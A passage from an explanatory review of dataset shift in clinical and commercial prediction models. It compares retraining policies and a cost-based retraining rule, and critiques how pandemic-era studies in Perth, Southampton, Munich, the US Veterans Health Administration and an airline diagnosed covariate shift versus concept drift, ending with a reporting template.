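To judge the new model, they look only at cases where exactly one of the two models is right. If the new model is right on 60 of these and the old one on 40, then

z = (60 − 40) / √(60 + 40) = 2

They require a z of at least 1, which is a weak standard of evidence. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) also compares the two models on the same cases, but estimates the uncertainty by resampling blocks of consecutive cases. This is safer when neighbouring cases resemble each other, as they often do after a shock.

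The three-response policy performed worse than its designers had predicted when they tested it on 13 data streams. They scored each policy by counting correct predictions and subtracting a penalty for each action. When the penalty for retraining was no greater than the loss from one wrong prediction, a simpler policy that retrained either on a schedule or at every ADWIN alarm scored best on every stream. Removing the staged trial, and with it the option of rolling back, improved the three-response policy on 11 of the 13 streams.

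It did better when each retraining was counted as equal to many wrong predictions. On four streams, it clearly beat scheduled retraining, retraining at every alarm and never retraining over a range of these values. On one of these streams, the range ran from 237 to 961 wrong predictions per retraining. Below that range, frequent retraining did better, and above it, never retraining was best.

Rolling back did not provide the expected protection against corrupted data either. In 22 of 30 runs on a stream with subtle corruption, the policy rolled back at least once after the corruption began, but it scored lower than both retraining policies in all 30 runs.

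This caution also delays any switch to a new model. With outcomes arriving 800 cases late, collecting enough labels, retraining and completing both stages of the trial took about 6,400 cases at the default settings. A department with 100 arrivals a day would need about nine weeks, and a temporary shock may have passed by then. The hospital could shorten the trial, but it would have less evidence that the new model is better.

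#### A threshold based on costs

Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, offers a simple rule for the decision to retrain. Churn cost is the cost of retraining when nothing has changed, including staff time, computing and the risk that the new model is worse. Bias cost is the loss from keeping an outdated model after a shift. The rule is to retrain when

P(shift) > churn cost / bias cost

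If retraining has the same churn cost whether or not there has been a shift, and removes the whole loss when there has, the two options are simple to compare. Not retraining has an expected cost of P(shift) × bias cost, so retraining is the better choice exactly when the churn cost is less than that product.

In Katz's example, retraining costs about $1,000 and an outdated model loses $500 a day. If the model would otherwise stay in use for ten days after a shift, it would lose $5,000, so retraining is worthwhile once the probability of a shift exceeds 20%. If the shift will last only three days, the loss is $1,500 and the probability has to exceed 67%. Katz recommends doubling and halving the cost estimates to see whether the decision changes.

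The probability of a shift depends on outside knowledge as well as on data, and Katz suggests raising it around known events such as a new policy. Suppose the gambler who bets on older patients has reached a wealth of 10. In this simple bet, wealth is the likelihood ratio, so the outcomes are ten times as likely under the new admission rate as under the old one. In a quiet week, when the hospital would have put the chance of such a change at 1%, this evidence raises it to only 9%. Just after managers have announced a review of admissions, when the chance might be 50%, the same evidence raises it to 91%. With a threshold of 20%, the hospital should retrain only in the second case.

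Katz's rule does not distinguish between types of shift, but the bias cost depends on the type. For shock A the bias cost is zero, so the hospital should not retrain even if it is certain that the inputs have changed. The rule should therefore use the probability of a change that retraining can repair.

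## What pandemic studies called the change, and what they tested

Many studies of the COVID-19 pandemic report that a predictive model became less accurate and attribute the decline to covariate shift, concept drift or both. Most researchers tested whether the inputs had changed and tracked accuracy. They rarely compared the outcomes of similar cases before and after the shock, so the evidence often does not support their explanation.

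### Rising bed error near Perth

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, studied a real emergency department similar to the invented one, at a hospital near Perth, Western Australia. Their boosted decision tree model predicts admission from what staff record at triage, the first assessment of how urgently a patient needs care. Of the 589,310 visits in the data, they used 133,814 from 2016 and 2017 to develop the model. They then tested it on the rest, from 2018 to 2023, one quarter at a time.

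The inputs clearly changed. The PSI exceeded 0.25 for the presenting complaint in all but one quarter, and for the time since a patient's last visit in most quarters after 2020. A domain classifier separated the two periods with a ROC AUC of 0.701.

| | 2016–2017 | 2018–2023, original model | 2018–2023, retrained half-yearly | 2018–2023, retrained quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
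| Brier score | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.012 | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| Daily bed error | 0.035 | 7.42 | 4.02 | 4.48 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed rates among patients with similar predictions. For the bed error, the researchers added up the predicted probabilities for each day's arrivals, compared the total with the actual admissions, and averaged the difference over each quarter. With about 183 arrivals a day, chance would make even a perfectly calibrated model miss by about 4 beds on a typical day, so the figure of 0.035 is possible only if days with too many predicted admissions cancel out days with too few. The later error of 7.42 beds, for about 208 arrivals a day, means the average prediction was wrong by about 3.6 percentage points.

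Williams and colleagues use "covariate drift" for changes in the inputs and "concept drift" for "how these changes impact model performance". By that definition, any drop in performance caused by a new mix of patients is concept drift, even if the hospital admits each kind of patient at the same rate as before. Williams and colleagues did not test whether P(Y|X) had changed.

### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

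ROC AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. If every prediction were 5 percentage points too high, the order would stay the same, but the bed forecast would be wrong. A model can therefore separate high-risk from low-risk patients well and still give inaccurate risks, as *Perioperative risk scores* explains.

The Perth figures are compatible with either covariate shift or concept drift, as extending the earlier recalibration example shows. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 10% chance of admission for half of a hospital's patients and a 40% chance for the other half, who have either complaint A or complaint B.

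| | Before | New mix of complaints | New admission rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of arrivals with complaint A | 25% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Share of arrivals with complaint B | 25% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Admission rate, complaint A | 30% | 30% | 35% |
| Admission rate, complaint B | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| Predicted admissions per 200 arrivals | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Actual admissions per 200 arrivals | 50 | 55 | 55 |
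| ROC AUC | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The new mix is pure covariate shift and the new rule is concept drift, but both improve the ranking slightly and leave the forecast 5 beds too low.

Comparing admission rates for each complaint between the two periods would distinguish the two cases. Williams and colleagues had an outcome for every patient, and a ROC AUC of 0.701 suggests that many patients in each period were similar to patients in the other. They could probably have compared patients with the same complaint, triage category and age group.

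Their use of SMOTE, which adds artificial cases of the rarer outcome to the training data, may also have contributed to the bed error. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found that such corrections made logistic models overestimate risk, even when 30% of cases had the outcome, as in Perth. But the bed error was only 0.47 in one later quarter, so a large constant bias is unlikely.

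Retraining cut the bed error by 40% to 46%, but this does not identify the cause either. Each retrained model was trained on all the earlier data, so the last one had about four times as many training cases as the original. The extra cases alone could explain the higher ROC AUC. The bed error also kept rising in the retrained models, perhaps because recent patients were a small part of a growing training set. The worst quarter was in early 2022, during Western Australia's first major COVID-19 wave.

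### A sicker mix of patients

*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) defines concept drift as a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. Its example is a pandemic in which models of hospital occupancy fail because admissions shift towards higher-risk patients, as COVID-19 complications increase and people with milder illness stay away. As in the fever example, whether this change in who comes to hospital is covariate shift or concept drift depends on what the model's inputs record. Faust and colleagues do not specify the inputs, so neither label is certain.

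The researchers could not have settled such a case with their own monitoring platform, which tracks a Mayo Clinic model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. They had no system for collecting outcomes, so they monitored the model's inputs and predictions but not concept drift. Over two years the average prediction rose by 0.005% a day, which they considered small. That adds up to nearly 4%, and without outcomes they could not tell whether the need for palliative care had risen too.

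For their definition, Faust and colleagues cite a Southampton study, *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues, 2021). The Southampton researchers trained an admission model on 40,309 emergency attendances. Its ROC AUC was 0.856 on 37,367 later attendances from before the lockdown of 23 March 2020, and 0.826 on 4,726 from the lockdown to the end of April. Average precision rose over the same period because the hospital admitted a larger share of patients. The researchers were more cautious than Faust and colleagues, writing that it was difficult to tell whether the drop in ROC AUC came from concept drift or from more patients of the kinds that the model predicted poorly.

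The second explanation is plausible. Fewer people walked in, and fewer came with wounds or head injuries. If such patients were easy for the model to identify as unlikely to be admitted, having fewer of them would make admitted and discharged patients harder to tell apart overall. ROC AUC would then fall even if the admission rate for each kind of patient stayed the same.

Duckworth and colleagues followed the model's SHAP attributions from week to week. Respiration rate and mode of arrival became more important, and the recorded complaint less so. They propose that a fall in performance without a significant change in attributions is "directly indicative of concept drift". This pattern is a reasonable clue, but average attributions can stay the same while the mix of patients changes. In Southampton the attributions did change, so the rule did not apply. Duckworth and colleagues concluded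 that they could not formally detect concept drift.

They also found changes in record-keeping. At first the system had no category for COVID-19, so staff used vague complaints such as "unwell adult". If many of these patients had COVID-19, the admission rate for that complaint could rise because of an illness the inputs did not record. Staff also measured vital signs in a larger share of patients. If they had previously measured them mainly in people who looked ill, the presence of a measurement would now be a weaker sign of illness. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) shows that a change in what staff record can alter both the observed inputs and their relation to the outcome, even if the patients are the same.

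### Twenty-two deaths in Munich

Two German studies used records from a Munich university hospital to predict death after surgery, and tested their models on the same 2,251 patients who had operations in April and May 2020, 22 of whom died. Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, called the change covariate shift. Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, called it both covariate shift and concept drift.

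In the first study, the ROC AUC of a boosted tree model fell from 0.951 to 0.914, while the area under its precision-recall curve (AUPR), which averages precision over all levels of recall, fell from 0.144 to 0.074. Because deaths are rare, AUPR can halve while ROC AUC hardly moves. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients die, and a model ranks 30 survivors as higher risk than all 10. Its ROC AUC is 0.97, and staff would have to flag 40 patients to catch every death, a precision of 25%. If the model ranks 60 survivors above the deaths, ROC AUC is still 0.94, but precision is only 14%.

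At the researchers' chosen cut-off, the model flagged 17 of the 22 patients who died (77%), compared with 72% before the pandemic. It also flagged 10.6% of survivors, up from 7.3%. An influx of older and sicker patients could produce these extra false alarms without any change in P(Y|X), so covariate shift is a plausible explanation. Andonov and colleagues showed that the patients differed, but did not test whether the risk for similar patients had stayed the same.

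Kagerbauer and colleagues trained 269 models automatically. On average, ROC AUC fell from 0.92 in January to March 2020 to 0.87 in April and May, and AUPR fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The fall in AUPR looks larger than it might otherwise because the early 2020 value was high. Average AUPR was only 0.12 on the validation data from 2014 to 2019, so it had nearly doubled by early 2020 without any shock. The very small p-values do not show that the decline would recur in other patients, because they come from comparing hundreds of models on the same few deaths.

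Their evidence for concept drift is that the best models before the pandemic used different inputs from the best models during it. With 22 deaths, chance strongly affects which model scores best. Covariate shift can also change the ranking. For example, the performance of a model that relies on codes for types of surgery may drop more than that of others when the hospital postpones planned operations.

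The researchers ruled out a change in the outcome rate because mortality was about 1% in both periods. But 22 deaths are compatible with a true mortality rate anywhere from 0.6% to 1.5%.

The long reference window also made older trends look like effects of the pandemic. Andonov and colleagues found that the ASA score, an anaesthetist's rating of how ill a patient is, was missing for 29% of patients before the pandemic and 20% during the first wave. They suggested that anaesthetists attached more importance to the score once the pandemic began. But in Kagerbauer and colleagues' data, the share of patients without a score was already down to 16% in January to March 2020. The proportion of rated patients in ASA class 3 had also risen by then, from 19.6% to 25.2%, and rose only to 26.2% in the first wave. Their table gives a KS p-value of 1.000 for the earlier change in ASA scores, although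 the published counts imply a highly significant difference. The models were still performing well in early 2020, so this earlier change is unlikely to explain their later decline.

### Testing inputs and outcomes separately

*Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19* (Garg, Shukla and colleagues, 2021) used separate methods for P(X) and P(Y|X). An airline's model predicted whether customers would buy an add-on, such as seat selection. Its area under the curve fell from 75% in training to 50%, which is no better than chance.

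For P(X), the researchers used a subset scan, which searches for groups of new cases whose inputs are unusual compared with the training data. For P(Y|X), they used a causal forest, a collection of decision trees that estimates how an intervention changes the outcome for each kind of case. They treated the pandemic as the intervention and estimated

τ(x) = P(purchase | x, pandemic) − P(purchase | x, before)

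This is zero for every x if P(Y|X) has not changed. The researchers trained the forest on earlier bookings and on bookings between March and August 2020, then applied it to September. They reported covariate shift in several inputs and concept drift in the probability of purchase.

Their simulation gives reason to doubt the second finding. They changed only the rate at which customers arrived before a flight, but the causal forest still found a higher probability of purchase for 23.3% of the test cases and a lower one for 0.6%. They took this as a sign that the method worked well. But if customers made their choices as before, these results were either false alarms or the effect of something the forest's two inputs did not capture, such as which seats were still free. Running the forest on two ordinary periods would have shown how often it finds drift without a shock.

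The analysis of real bookings used five inputs, including trip length and number of passengers, but not price. If the airline had cut its prices during the pandemic, more customers of each kind might have bought a seat, even if their response to any given price had not changed. The result therefore supports concept drift given those five inputs, but does not establish that customers' preferences changed.

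A simpler calculation can give a first estimate of each change. A fixed model's average prediction can change only if the inputs do, so any change in the outcome rate beyond the change in that average must come from a change in P(Y|X) or from flaws in the model. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* uses this method for a score developed on 2015 data.

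| Change since 2015, in percentage points | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rate | −1.19 | +0.34 | +1.61 | +0.90 |
| Due to the inputs | +0.37 | +1.10 | +1.39 | +1.92 |
| Remainder | −1.56 | −0.76 | +0.22 | −1.02 |

The outcome rate was almost the same in 2019 as in 2015 because the two parts nearly cancelled each other out. The score's ROC AUC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86 throughout, so monitoring it would not have detected either part.

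### A decline that began before the pandemic

The same calculation is useful for a much larger study of a risk score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, analysed 27.8 million observations. Each December from 2016 to 2020, they calculated every veteran's risk of being hospitalised or dying within 90 days, and compared it with what had happened by the following March.

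| Year of score | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Outcome rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.1% | 3.0% |

Kolla and colleagues attributed the loss of performance to changes in the inputs and in the outcome rate, but retraining the model without the inputs they suspected did not reduce the loss. ROC AUC was stable, while calibration worsened for the patients at highest risk. Outcomes became about a fifth less common while the average predicted risk hardly changed, which is better evidence for a change in P(Y|X) than for covariate shift. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

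The timing also makes the pandemic an unlikely main cause. The outcome rate fell most between the December 2018 scores and the December 2019 scores, whose 90-day outcome period ended in March 2020. Even if no veteran had been hospitalised or died in the last two weeks of that period, the rate would have dropped by only about 16%, compared with the actual 20%. Precision among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk fell by 2.7 percentage points between the 2018 and 2019 scores, and by a further 1.4 points between the 2019 and 2020 scores.

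The researchers made separate comparisons for the years before the pandemic (2016 to 2018) and for its onset (2019 to 2020), and neither covers the step from 2018 to 2019. A change in how records captured hospital stays or in where veterans received care would fit the timing.

### Why the labels disagree

| Study | Name for the change | Evidence | Direct test of P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | covariate drift, concept drift | inputs, accuracy | no |
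| Duckworth and colleagues | data drift | inputs, attributions, accuracy | no |
| Andonov and colleagues | covariate shift | patient characteristics, accuracy | no |
| Kagerbauer and colleagues | covariate shift, concept drift | inputs, accuracy, choice of best model | no |
| Garg and colleagues | covariate shift, concept drift | inputs, purchases for given inputs | yes |
| Kolla and colleagues | performance drift | inputs, outcome rate, accuracy | no |

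Some of the disagreement is only about words. *dashi* (2026), a paper on software for studying these changes, defines concept shift narrowly, requiring P(X) to stay the same. The inputs certainly changed in Southampton and Munich, so neither case could count as concept shift under this definition, even if doctors had also changed their decisions. The term "performance drift" avoids this problem because it refers only to the loss of accuracy, but it does not help anyone choose a repair.

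Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same definitions. When a cause such as a new infection or a price cut goes unrecorded, the diagnosis depends on which inputs the researchers included. When the inputs in the two windows overlap little, it may be impossible to tell which kind of shift affected some cases. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a change in P(Y|X) is not well defined when the two windows contain different inputs. The replacement it proposes is a new definition of concept drift rather than a better estimate of the old one.

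Changes in how outcomes are recorded cause further confusion. Butler and colleagues give the example of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. When doctors adopted a definition based on failing organs instead of signs of inflammation, different patients received the label. A model trained on the old labels would appear to show concept drift, although the patients' illness had not changed.

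In a less obvious choice of this kind, the Perth study counts patients who left without waiting for treatment as discharges, although the plan in its registration, ANZCTR's *Evaluating the ability of machine learning to predict hospital admissions* (2024), was to exclude them. If longer waits led more people to leave, the recorded admission rate for a given kind of patient would fall even if doctors' decisions stayed the same. Repeating the analysis without these patients would show how much they affect the results.

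### Whether retraining makes the label unimportant

The distinction between covariate shift and concept drift may hardly matter to a hospital if retraining can repair a model after either. The Perth results support this view, and a second study from the city supports it more strongly. In *Optimising retraining frequency for a paediatric emergency department admission prediction model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) simulated nine retraining schedules on 409,307 presentations at Perth Children's Hospital. In 2024, the bed error was 10.6 for a model that was never retrained and 1.79 for one retrained weekly, and the hospital would not have needed to diagnose the change to get this benefit. Monthly retraining was nearly as good as weekly over the whole five years, with average errors of 2.73 and 2.57 beds.

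An emergency department can retrain its model on post-shock outcomes soon after a shock, because it learns within hours or days whether it has admitted a patient. A bank that must wait a year to see which borrowers default has to decide whether to trust its model before it can retrain on such outcomes.

The choice of retraining data also depends on the diagnosis, because old cases can be misleading after concept drift. The first Perth study kept all the old cases, and its bed error continued to rise.

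If the cause is a recording fault, retraining can make the fault permanent. At the Mayo Clinic, the number of troponin tests, which detect heart damage, seemed to decline gradually because the laboratory had adopted a new code that was not linked to the model's input. The team solved the problem by linking it. Faust and colleagues use the example of a missing laboratory code to explain why they would not want a model to update itself automatically. The model would learn a new meaning for the missing values when the right response was to repair the data system.

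Andonov and colleagues warn against retraining too early. After they added first-wave patients to the training data, their boosted tree model scored an AUPR of 0.052 in the following months, compared with 0.150 for the old model. This result gives their warning limited support, because first-wave patients made up only about 2% of the new training data, and the new model also had different settings and used 275 inputs instead of 587. The two models may also have been scored on different patients. The old model's sensitivity of 67.2% matches 41 of the 61 deaths in that period, but the new model's sensitivity of 46.2% and its interval of 19.2% to 74.9% match 6 of 13 deaths.

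*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* used regression interactions to test whether risk factors for death in intensive care had changed between 2010 and 2020. After adjustment, 15 of 37 associations differed between eras. But in later data the model still ranked patients by risk about as well, and its calibration slope stayed near 1, so adjusting the baseline risk would have corrected most of the error.

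That repair fails if the relations among risks have changed more. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* simulated simultaneous changes in case mix, outcome rate and the effect of an input. Correcting only the intercept left calibration slopes of about 0.75. Correcting the slope as well brought them to between 0.95 and 1.00, but with more variation between runs. Full retraining does not always restore calibration either. In *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, regular updates to cardiovascular models had a negligible effect on calibration, which the researchers attributed partly to large changes in the outcome rate.

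Routine retraining is therefore sensible where outcomes arrive quickly and the records are sound. But its success is not evidence of concept drift, because retraining can also help after covariate shift.

### A template for reporting a diagnosis

A report should allow for more than one kind of change at once, because a shock can change both P(X) and P(Y|X). *Validation is not enough*, a study of deployed clinical models, treats its categories of drift as overlapping. The example below is for the invented hospital after shocks A and B together, with sample counts close to what the true rates would give.

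| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs conditioned on | Every input used to decide which cases are similar, and important ones left out | Age group only; no measure of how ill patients were |
| Windows | Dates, number of cases and any period left out | 1,000 arrivals in April before the shock and 1,000 in April after it; transition weeks excluded |
| Overlap | Number of comparable cases in each window, and cases that have no counterpart | 300 older patients before and 75 after; 700 younger patients before and 925 after; none without a counterpart |
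| Labels available | Share of cases with outcomes, follow-up time and any change in the outcome's definition | All outcomes known; same definition of admission in both windows |
| Test | Method, main assumption and result, including any check on ordinary periods | Comparison of admission rates within age groups, assuming independent patients; z = −4.8 for older patients and 0 for younger ones; no difference between two earlier Aprils |
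| Effect size | Change in outcomes for similar cases, with its uncertainty, and the effect on the model | Older patients' admission rate fell from 60% to 29%, a drop of 19 to 42 points; younger patients' rate changed by less than 4 points in either direction; drift added 2.3 points to the error rate at the new age mix |
| What remains undetermined | Explanations that the data cannot separate | Whether doctors changed their rule or older patients arrived less ill; whether the change will last |

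The diagnosis in this example is concept drift within age groups and a change in the age mix. If nobody has tested whether P(Y|X) changed, the report should state that the inputs changed but their relation to outcomes was not tested, even if the model has become less accurate.
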